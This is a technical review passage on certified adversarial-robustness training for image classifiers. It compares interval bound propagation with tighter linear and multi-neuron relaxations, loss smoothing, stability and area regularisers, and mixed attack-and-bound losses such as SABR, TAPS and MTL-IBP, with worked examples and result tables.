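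The CROWN relaxation can jump wherever an unstable neuron's interval is centred on zero. hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable and active, because it then replaces the rectangle with the exact function. IBP and parallel lines never jump. The slope of the parallel lines, u/(u − l), tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero, so the relaxation approaches the exact function continuously in both cases.

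The other property is sensitivity, which concerns how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Suppose a training step moves the first-layer weights a distance δ along the gradient. IBP only adds, multiplies by constants and cuts off at zero, so its bound is piecewise linear in δ. Linear relaxation also divides, since u and l in the slope u/(u − l) both depend on δ, and every later layer combines many such fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials in δ whose degree can reach

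2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. With four hidden layers of 400 neurons, the limit is about 1.4 × 10¹². This is a worst case, but even a much lower degree allows many local optima in which gradient descent can stop. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1.

Every alternative to IBP therefore has at least one defect. The hBox bound has jumps, parallel lines have high sensitivity, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both. Jovanović and colleagues compared the bounds on six combinations of dataset and network, at radii of 0.3 or 8/255, except that CROWN needed too much memory to train the CIFAR-10 network. IBP gave the highest certified accuracy in five of the six combinations. In the other, a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1 percent and IBP reached 40.4 percent.

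These bounds differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of jumps. Jovanović and colleagues came closer by deliberately loosening IBP, widening every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount at both ends. In a second version, the extra width varied between zero and that amount in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bound tighter but discontinuous. When that amount was 1, the continuous version averaged 80.0 percent certified accuracy over four runs. The sawtooth version reached 81.8 percent with one jump per unit, 79.0 percent with 300 and 57.0 percent with 1,000. The extra tightness helped when jumps were rare, but frequent jumps outweighed it.

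Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the defects of existing relaxations, but none of their modifications outperformed IBP. For instance, if CROWN always uses the lower line of slope 1, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears when a neuron becomes inactive. Using that line for inactive neurons as well removes the jump but makes the bound much looser. Both variants gave worse training results than CROWN.

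Two other results in their appendix weaken the case. On the fully connected MNIST network, the 74.0 percent reported for IBP is the best of ten random seeds, and the average is 70.7 percent, about the same as the 70.5 percent from the single CROWN-IBP run. The ranking also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1 on the same network, parallel lines reached 92.5 percent, CROWN 91.6 and IBP 89.5. CROWN's loss is discontinuous at any radius, so classifying losses as continuous or not cannot explain why the order changes. It probably changes because only unstable neurons cause jumps and divisions, and a smaller box leaves fewer neurons unstable.

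### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity are what hold tight relaxations back, removing them should let the tighter bound win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average under random noise:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)], where η is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

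The noise is added to the weights during training, not to the input, so this is unrelated to randomized smoothing. If L doesn't grow too fast, the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable and its local minima are shallower. In the one-weight example, a little noise turns the drop from 1 to 0 into a steep slope that passes through about 0.5 at w = 0. On a small network, a noise level of σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

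Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the paper estimates its gradient in two ways. One, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each change, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered it, without differentiating the bound. The following table gives certified accuracy in percent for a three-layer network with about 5,000 to 7,000 weights. A complete verifier checked all the networks, so none benefits from being certified with the bound it was trained on. The table lists the paper's DeepPoly relaxation as CROWN, because the two are equivalent.

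| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

IBP does better than CROWN in all four rows with ordinary gradients, but CROWN does better in all four with PGPE. Part of this reversal comes from IBP getting worse under PGPE, which searches only 128 random directions per step and is a poor optimiser for a loss that was already well behaved. Smoothing produces the best network overall only at the smaller radii. At the two larger radii, CROWN's lead over IBP under PGPE is less than half a point, and ordinary IBP training remains the best of the four options.

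PGPE is also very slow, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The other estimator, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It only doubles the compute needed for training, so Balauca and colleagues could use it on five-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS certified 54.91 percent. The best competitor on the same architecture, a method that mixes an attack with IBP bounds, certified 53.81 percent, and plain IBP certified 45.36 percent. On a wider network, the lead over the mixed method grew to three points. But CROWN without smoothing had already reached 53.16 percent on the first network, almost eight points above IBP, so the paradox of looser bounds training better networks hardly arose at this radius and depth.

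It is also unclear why RGS works, because averaging gradients leaves out the effect of a jump. At w = 0 in the one-weight example, the slope of the bound is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the average gradient is about +0.5. With σ = 0.1, the true gradient of the smoothed bound is about −3.5, because it includes the drop. RGS may therefore help by reducing sensitivity rather than by restoring continuity.

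Tight relaxations still fall short at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS reached 25.25 percent certified accuracy, compared with 29.12 percent for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the result to 29.25 percent. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require simplifying the network more than a tight bound does. They also say it is unknown whether discontinuity and sensitivity fully explain the paradox.

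### When interval bounds are exact

That suspicion points to what IBP training does to the weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures this with propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 that its bounds are almost useless. For two layers without activation functions and an input box of equal radius in every coordinate, the tightness of an output is

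τ = (sum of its row in |W₂W₁|) / (sum of its row in |W₂||W₁|).

For the two-neuron example without its ReLUs, these sums are 2 and 4, so τ = 0.5. Changing the second row of W₁ from (1, −1) to (1, 1) makes both sums 4, so τ = 1.

The difference comes from the paths between an input and an output, each of which runs through one hidden neuron and contributes the product of its two weights. In the original example, the paths from x₂ contribute +1 and −1, which cancel in the true output but not in IBP. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network on every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, no two paths have contributions of opposite signs. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some others.

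The condition severely limits what the network can compute. Take two inputs and two outputs, and suppose all the weights involved are non-zero. Four paths connect them through any one hidden neuron, and the product of the four contributions is positive because each of the four weights occurs in it twice. If IBP is exact, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as its paths, so the product of the four entries must also be positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth.

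For a classifier, this means that all class scores must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its exact opposite. If brightening either of two pixels raises the score for class A, then brightening either one must raise the score for class B, or brightening either one must lower it. In a d × d matrix W₂W₁, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Zero weights can avoid this constraint. If each hidden neuron receives only one input and no two neurons share an input, a single path joins each input to each output and nothing can cancel, but the first layer then only rescales its inputs.

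### Tightness in trained networks

The exact ratio is intractable in a ReLU network, so the paper estimates it using an infinitely small box around each input, where the active neurons form a linear network. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5 percent of the exact value for radii up to 0.05.

Tightness is low before training. For two linear layers with random normal weights and n hidden neurons, it is roughly √(π/(2n)), or about 0.056 for n = 500, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights doesn't help because it changes the best possible box and the IBP box by the same factor. The paper also proves that, in linear networks, reducing the extra loss that IBP assigns to perturbations cannot lower tightness to first order. The proof assumes, among other things, that weight changes affect the best possible box much less, in proportion to its size, than they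 affect the IBP box.

The following measurements come from a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that does not use IBP bounds, IBP-R adds them as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates a smaller box inside the allowed set. Accuracies are given as standard / certified in percent, and those for COLT and IBP-R are published values.

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracies, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracies, 8/255 |
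|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

Standard accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises, but the pattern for certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, and IBP has the lowest with a tightness of 0.803. At 8/255, the two networks with a tightness above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy. A strong verifier can evidently certify networks with loose interval bounds when the radius is small, and the standard accuracy that IBP gives up there brings little benefit.

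The size of the propagated box determines how tight the network becomes. SABR varies this size independently of the training radius, and networks trained with boxes of equal size were similarly tight even when their training radii differed. For a seven-layer network at radius 2/255, shrinking the box improved both standard and certified accuracy until the box's radius was 0.4 times the full radius, by which point tightness had dropped below 0.5.

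When networks had to certify their training images with IBP at 2/255, accuracy rose and tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers, and both trends reversed in deeper networks. Widening the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept improving accuracy, by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness declined slowly. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy on the test set from 55.85 to 56.18 percent for IBP and from 60.87 to 62.03 percent for IBP-R. The paper states that width helped in every setting, but its table shows a slight fall for IBP at 8/255, from 34.17 to 33.98 percent.

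A theorem about narrow layers suggests why width matters. Suppose the data lie along only k independent directions in a much larger input space. A linear layer with k neurons can compress each data point and a second layer can restore it perfectly, but they do not restore a box around the point. For randomly oriented data with k = 100, IBP widens the box about 64-fold, and even the tightest possible box is about eight times as wide as the input box. A layer as wide as the input avoids the problem because it can pass on each coordinate separately.

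### Limits of convex relaxations

IBP and linear relaxation both treat each ReLU separately. The tightest relaxation of this kind, which encloses every unstable ReLU in its triangle, still gave y ≤ 3 in the two-neuron example, where the true maximum is 2. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) call this limitation the single-neuron convex barrier, meaning that no such relaxation gives exact bounds for all ReLU networks. They also cite a stronger result by Baader and colleagues, that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, so choosing different weights for the same function doesn't help. This does not conflict with theorems that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, because the result concerns exact bounds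 for an exact maximum.

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several ReLUs jointly. In the two-neuron example, it can use the convex hull of all reachable combinations of inputs and neuron values, the smallest convex set containing them. Since y is a linear function of the neuron values, its maximum over the hull equals its true maximum, so the bound becomes y ≤ 2.

Mao and colleagues asked whether including enough neurons would make the bounds exact for every network. They considered the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which uses the full convex hull for each layer, and found a small network that defeats it. With x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], let

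u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5), f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, so f is a ReLU network. When both u₁ and u₂ are positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 1. When one of them is zero, its term contributes 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 1. But u can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the convex hull contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point because they only connect neighbouring layers, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

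For any convex polytope of inputs and any number T, Mao and colleagues construct a network whose bound is off by at least T. They extend the incompleteness result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers at once, and to networks with non-polynomial activations such as tanh.

These theorems show that no convex relaxation of fixed reach is exact on every network, but exact bounds are still possible on a suitably built one. Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be expressed as a ReLU network that a layerwise multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, and that adding a polynomial number of neurons to an existing network is enough to obtain one. Single-neuron relaxations can't do this for every such function, and the maximum of two inputs is a counterexample. Dividing the input set into convex pieces and bounding each piece separately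 also restores exactness, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

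## Loss terms added to keep bounds tight

IBP training tightens bounds by minimising them directly, and *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* attributes the method's low standard accuracy to this heavy regularisation. A lighter approach keeps an ordinary or adversarial loss and adds a term, called a regulariser, that favours weights for which bounds are tight. A low value of this term does not certify any image, so a verifier still has to check the trained network. Researchers have also added regularisers to IBP training to stabilise its early phase.

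### Penalising large weights

The simplest regulariser is the L1 penalty, λ·Σ|w|, summed over all the weights. Its gradient, λ·sign(w), shrinks the weights just as the ε·sign(w) term does in the certified loss of a linear score, and weights that matter little to the task end up near zero. Smaller weights give narrower intervals with any activation function, so the penalty does not require ReLU.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured the effect of penalizing unstable ReLUs in an adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1. Their complete verifier used mixed-integer programming, which represents each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Without the penalty, it certified 19 of the first 100 images when allowed an hour per image. With the penalty, it certified 82.17 percent of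 the whole test set when allowed two minutes per image. The average number of unstable neurons per image fell from 1,518 to 505, while standard accuracy fell from 99.17 to 99.00 percent. Setting all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero raised certified accuracy to 89.13 percent. This hardly changed the number of unstable neurons, so the gain probably came from having fewer variables in the solver's constraints.

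The L1 penalty helps much less in networks trained with IBP, whose loss already shrinks the weights. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares up to three penalty coefficients with no penalty in each of five settings. The best coefficient raised certified accuracy from 98.21 to 98.26 percent on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 (five images in 10,000), from 55.45 to 55.99 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 19.04 to 19.82 percent on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the only coefficient tried lowered certified accuracy from 35.28 to 34.36 percent.

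### The ReLU stability loss

Xiao and colleagues also penalised unstable neurons directly. For a neuron whose input lies in [l, u], their ReLU stability loss is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative if the neuron is unstable and positive if both bounds have the same sign. For the range [−1, 1], the product is −1 and the loss is −tanh(1 − 1) = 0. For [0.5, 1.5], the product is 0.75 and the loss is −tanh(1 + 0.75) ≈ −0.94, close to the minimum of −1. A neuron with range [−1.5, −0.5], which is always off, has the same loss as one with range [0.5, 1.5], which is always on.

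If c is the centre of the interval and r its radius, then l·u = c² − r². A gradient step therefore narrows the interval and moves its centre further from zero, on whichever side it already lies. However, the loss can fall without the neuron becoming stable. Shrinking the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] lowers the loss from 0 to about −0.76, but the neuron can still switch on and off. The loss also has little effect on very wide intervals, because tanh is flat far from zero. For [−3, 3], the gradient with respect to u is about a millionth of its value for [−1, 1].

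The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic. Where memory allowed, Xiao and colleagues used a tighter version. It multiplies the matrices of successive layers together wherever the neurons between them are always active, which preserves cancellations. In the third layer of an MNIST network, an average of 43 neurons were unstable under this version, compared with 70 under plain IBP and 32 under the verifier's bounds, which take more computation.

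The table compares networks trained with and without the stability loss. All of them also use adversarial training, the L1 penalty and pruning. Each entry gives the value without the loss, then the value with it.

| Dataset and radius | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 / 101 | 6.43 / 0.49 | 98.94 / 98.68 | 91.58 / 94.33 |
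| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 / 102 | 11.80 / 2.78 | 97.75 / 97.33 | 77.99 / 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 / 234 | 21.75 / 13.50 | 64.64 / 61.12 | 45.53 / 45.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 / 54 | 82.91 / 22.33 | 50.69 / 40.45 | 7.09 / 20.27 |

Xiao and colleagues report speed-ups of 4 to 13 times on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times on CIFAR-10. These figures exclude the verifier's setup time for each problem, which was 4 to 10 seconds on MNIST and 39 to 73 seconds on CIFAR-10. With setup included, verification became 2.4 to 3 times faster on MNIST and 1.3 to 2.6 times faster on CIFAR-10. A larger weight on the stability loss made solving 65 times faster on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, but lowered standard accuracy by one percentage point.

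The stability loss requires an activation that is linear on each side of zero. Tanh is curved on both sides of zero, so fixing the sign of a tanh neuron's input does not make the neuron linear.

### The area of the relaxation

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, penalised the area of the triangle that encloses an unstable ReLU. Their method, IBP-R, minimises

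ℓ(x_adv) + ρ·Σ ½·max(−l, 0)·max(u, 0) + λ·Σ|w|.

Here ℓ(x_adv) is the loss on an attacked input, the first sum runs over the neurons, and the bounds come from IBP. The attack searches a box whose radius is 1.6 to 2.1 times the radius that the network must later withstand. A neuron with range [−1, 1] has an area of 0.5, and one with range [0.5, 1.5] has an area of 0 because it is stable.

For an unstable neuron the area is ½(r² − c²), so its gradient moves the interval in the same two ways as the stability loss, but with different strength. The area's gradient is three times as large for [−3, 3] as for [−1, 1], and it is zero once the neuron is stable. The paper restates the stability loss as tanh(1 − l·u), which is steepest at l·u = 1, where the neuron is already stable. This is not the function Xiao and colleagues used, which is steepest at l·u = −1.

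On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reaches nearly the same accuracies as COLT in about a third of the training time (see the earlier table of tightness). COLT uses a similar area term but trains the network in stages. IBP-R's certified accuracy was also 16 percentage points higher than that of the networks of Xiao and colleagues. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of the area term, because IBP-R also used a different architecture, stronger attacks during training, and a newer verifier that had 30 minutes per image instead of two. De Palma and colleagues also tuned their settings on the test images, as earlier papers had done.

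At 8/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy was 6.6 points below that of an IBP-trained network with about eight times as many parameters. One variant applies the area term only to images on which the attack fails, since tight bounds cannot help certify an image that has an adversarial example. At the same radius, this raised standard accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered certified accuracy by 0.3 points.

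### Larger linear regions

A ReLU network is affine on each region of its input space in which no neuron switches on or off. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, enlarged the region around each training point. Inside the region, the input of neuron j is a linear function vⱼ·x + aⱼ, and the neuron switches where this function is zero. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance from x to the nearest such boundary is

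d_B(x) = minⱼ |vⱼ·x + aⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖₁.

A second distance, d_D, applies the same formula to the margins and is negative if the prediction is wrong. For a correctly classified point, the smaller of the two distances is a certified radius. If the smaller distance is d_D, it is also the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

At x = (0.8, 0) in the two-neuron example, each neuron has input 0.8 and coefficients whose absolute values sum to 2, so d_B = 0.4. The margin is 2.5 − 2x₁ = 0.9, which gives d_D = 0.45. The prediction is therefore certified up to a radius of 0.4, slightly less than the true limit of 0.45.

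The regulariser penalises both distances until they reach chosen targets γ_B and γ_D:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The term's gradient moves the nearest boundaries away from each training point. Since d_B is a ratio, it stays the same when all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias shrink by the same factor, so the term lacks the loophole in the stability loss. To speed up training, Croce and colleagues average over several of the nearest boundaries and gradually reduce their number.

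Combined with adversarial training, the regulariser gave 96.4 percent certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, compared with 94.3 percent for the stability loss on the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the two methods certified about the same share of images, but the regulariser had higher standard accuracy, at 64.62 percent compared with 61.12 percent. The comparison is approximate because Croce and colleagues certified only the first 1,000 test images and combined two verifiers.

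Verifying 1,000 MNIST images took almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary network and 35 to 79 minutes on regularised ones. Each image had a two-minute limit, so the first figure is close to the maximum possible and the true speed-up may be much larger. The verifier settled about 1 percent of the images on the ordinary network and at least 99.3 percent on the regularised ones.

Croce and colleagues also trained networks without the region term for perturbations measured by Euclidean length. On a ten-layer network for German traffic signs, the average certified radius was 0.12 without the term and 0.64 with it. Certified radii were smaller without the term on all six networks tested, but attacks did not consistently find closer adversarial examples. The region term therefore mainly affects how much a verifier can prove. It requires an activation made of straight segments, so it also works for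 leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero.

### Shortening the IBP ramp

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, changed IBP training so that it could increase ε to its full value much faster. They first addressed the growth of intervals in an untrained network. A random ReLU layer with n inputs multiplies the average interval width by

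(n/2)·E|w|,

where E|w| is the average absolute weight. With a common initialisation, this factor reaches 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. For the layers of 512 inputs considered earlier, this makes the weights about 13 times smaller. Such small weights also weaken the signal from the image, which can slow learning at first.

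They also added batch normalisation after every layer except the output. For each neuron, it subtracts the input's average over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Earlier certified training had used it in only some layers or not at all. Batch normalisation restores the signal but also widens the intervals again, so their width no longer stays constant from layer to layer.

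Two regularisers act while ε is increasing. The tightness term compares the average interval width Δᵢ in each of the m hidden layers with the input width Δ₀:

(1/(τm))·Σᵢ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ).

With τ = 0.5, the loss term penalises a layer only if its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input intervals. Its gradient shrinks the weights that cause this growth but becomes very weak when the layer's interval width Δᵢ is huge. This may be why the term works better with the new initialisation, which starts training with narrower intervals.

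The balancing term compares active neurons, whose whole interval is positive, with inactive ones, whose whole interval is negative. For each layer, it computes the ratio α of their contributions to the average interval centre and the ratio β of their contributions to the variance of the centres. It adds a penalty when either ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. For example, one active neuron centred at 9 and nine inactive neurons centred at −1 give α = 1, which incurs no penalty, and β = 9, which does. When inactive neurons dominate, the gradient raises the centres of both groups.

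Both terms fade to zero as ε reaches its final value. The table shows the effect of each change on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained for 160 epochs. Certification used only IBP.

| Changes to IBP training | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| Batch normalisation in all hidden layers | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| The same, with new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
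| The same, with new initialisation and tightness term | 46.92 | 33.26 |
| All changes, including the balancing term | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Batch normalisation made the largest difference. Using the new initialisation without the two loss terms lowered both accuracies. Using both terms without the new initialisation gave 33.66 percent certified accuracy, so the initialisation helps when combined with them. Earlier work by Xu and colleagues reached 33.38 percent after 2,000 passes, with about 22 times as much GPU time. On Tiny ImageNet, 80 passes gave 17.64 percent certified accuracy, compared with 15.86 percent for earlier training with 800 passes.

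According to Kaulen and colleagues, all leading certified training methods now use this regularisation. The tightness term and batch normalisation can be used with other activations, but the balancing term and the factor of ½ in the formula for interval growth both depend on ReLU.

### Stability by switching neurons off

A ReLU neuron can become stable by staying on or by staying off, and IBP favours staying off. An active neuron passes its whole interval to the next layer, while an inactive one outputs exactly zero. Switching neurons off therefore tightens IBP bounds, but a neuron that is off for every image contributes nothing to the classification.

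Shi and colleagues counted active and inactive neurons in the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They used the new initialisation and both regularisers throughout, and varied the two steps of batch normalisation.

| Batch normalisation | Active (%) | Inactive (%) | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 90.6 | 42.6 | 30.1 |
| Subtracting the average only | 13.5 | 84.7 | 44.6 | 31.9 |
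| Dividing by the deviation only | 16.9 | 80.4 | 45.6 | 32.2 |
| Both | 21.3 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 34.4 |

Both accuracies rise with the share of active neurons, as expected if inactive neurons reduce capacity. But batch normalisation also helps ordinary training, so the table cannot separate that benefit from the effect of having more active neurons. The balancing term is a more direct test. Adding it to the other changes raised certified accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over 160 passes but by only 0.15 over 70, which is less than the variation between runs. The percentages of active neurons also describe individual images, so a neuron that is inactive for one image may be active for another. Only neurons that are inactive for all images are lost completely.

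CROWN-IBP offers some further support. Its linear relaxation is exact for both active and inactive neurons, so it puts less pressure on training to switch neurons off. Without the balancing term, about 19 percent of its neurons were active, and neither the new initialisation nor the regularisers significantly changed its results.

In every row of the table, fewer than 3 percent of the neurons are unstable, so a stability loss would have few neurons left to stabilize. This is consistent with a result by Lee and others, cited by Shi and colleagues, that such a loss did not improve certified training.

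The stability loss does not favour either state, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how many neurons it switched on or off. In a related test on MNIST, they replaced ReLUs that were active on less than 10 percent of the training images with zero, and ReLUs that were inactive on less than 10 percent with the identity function. This cut the number of unstable neurons from 503 to 278 and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.05 points, so many of the network's ReLUs were unnecessary.

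On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability loss reduced the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54, but standard accuracy fell by ten points. Certified accuracy nearly tripled, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28 to 26.78 percent, so the new network was probably less robust, though easier to verify. When Xiao and colleagues computed the same loss from plain interval bounds, standard accuracy was 46.19 percent and certified accuracy was 18.90 percent. This recovered more than half of the lost standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points.

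## Losses that combine attacks with certified bounds

The regularisers in the previous section penalise wide intervals, whether or not the resulting bounds would prove a prediction safe. The leading certified training methods since 2023 return to the IBP bound on the margin and combine it with the result of an attack. This combination estimates the worst-case loss but can fall below it, so, as with the regularisers, a verifier must supply every proof after training.

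### Training without a guarantee

Giving up certificates during training does little harm, because methods are judged by how many test images a verifier can certify on the finished network. Branch-and-bound computes its own sound bounds from the weights, so underestimating the worst-case loss during training may lower certified accuracy but cannot produce a false certificate.

Overestimates are also a problem, because they make IBP training tighten interval bounds further than branch-and-bound needs at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues list published results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, one of the mixed losses explained below. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, incomplete verification certified 51.35 percent of the test images, and branch-and-bound raised this to 63.24 percent. At 8/255, branch-and-bound added less than one percentage point, raising the figure from 34.64 to 35.44 percent.

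Relying on branch-and-bound shifts much of the computation from training to verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that training with AD-CERT, a 2026 method, took about seven hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while certifying the test set took three days.

### SABR

Müller and others (2023) kept IBP but applied it to a smaller box. Their method, SABR, computes its loss in three steps:

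1. Run an attack to find a point x_adv in the allowed set.
2. Choose λ between 0 and 1, and take a box of radius λε centred on x_adv. If the box sticks out of the allowed set, move its centre inwards until it fits.
3. Propagate this small box with IBP and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting margin bounds.

In the two-neuron example, suppose that λ = 0.2 and the attack finds (1, 0), where the margin takes its true minimum of 0.5. The small box is then centred at (0.8, 0), and both neurons are stable on it. IBP gives y ≤ 2.4 there, so the margin bound is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. On the full box, IBP gave a margin bound of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47.

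SABR's estimate depends on the attack. If PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off throughout the small box, and the loss is 0.08. This is far below the true worst case, so the SABR loss is not an upper bound.

With λ = 0 the method reduces to adversarial training, and with λ = 1 to IBP training. De Palma used λ = 0.7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.004 on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. Even a box this small can affect training because interval bounds grow so much from layer to layer. In the adversarially trained network measured earlier, the IBP output box was about 1,000 times as wide as the best possible one. Shrinking the input radius to a hundredth of its size would still leave the IBP box roughly ten times as wide as that best possible box.

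The original SABR also multiplied the bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which moves the loss further towards the attack. Running the attack over a larger radius has a similar effect, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

### TAPS and STAPS

TAPS, which Mao and others introduced in 2023, splits the network in two instead of shrinking the input box. IBP propagates the full input box through the first layers to get a box of hidden values. PGD then searches this hidden box for the point that most reduces the margin at the output. IBP overestimates the range of the hidden values, and PGD may underestimate how much they can reduce the margin, so the two errors partly cancel.

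COLT had already run attacks within boxes of hidden values. TAPS also connects the gradients of the two parts, so the loss at the output trains the early layers through their interval bounds.

An attack on hidden values removes only the slack that IBP would have added in the later layers. In the two-neuron example with the split after the ReLUs, IBP bounds both neurons by [0, 2], and the attack finds (2, 2). No input produces this pair, but it gives a margin of −1.5, the same as IBP alone. TAPS can therefore overestimate the worst-case loss as well as underestimate it. STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one, which reduces the slack in the early layers too.

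TAPS takes a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for each class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives formulas for the computation in one training step. By these formulas, SABR with eight attack steps takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training. TAPS takes 46 times as much when there are ten classes and each part of the network does half the computation, and STAPS adds another nine to that factor.

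### Expressive losses

A simpler way to combine the two is to mix their results. Let m_adv be the margins on an attacked input, m_IBP the margin bounds from IBP, and ℓ the cross-entropy computed from a set of margins. With a weight α between 0 and 1, three such losses are

CC-IBP: ℓ((1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP)

MTL-IBP: (1 − α)·ℓ(m_adv) + α·ℓ(m_IBP)

Exp-IBP: ℓ(m_adv)^(1−α) · ℓ(m_IBP)^α.

CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, MTL-IBP averages the two losses, and Exp-IBP takes their weighted geometric mean.

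In an example with two classes, an attack margin of 1.2, an IBP margin of −8 and α = 0.05, the attack alone gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.263, and IBP alone gives log(1 + e⁸) ≈ 8.000. The last two columns of the table give the size of each loss's derivative with respect to each margin, which measures how strongly training on that loss pushes the margin upwards.

| Loss | Calculation | Value | Push on attack margin | Push on IBP margin |
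|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | margin 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.95 × 0.263 + 0.05 × 8.000 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.050 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.263^0.95 × 8.000^0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

All three values are below log 2 ≈ 0.69. A sound certified loss below this level would prove the prediction safe, but these values do not, because the true worst-case margin could lie anywhere between −8 and 1.2.

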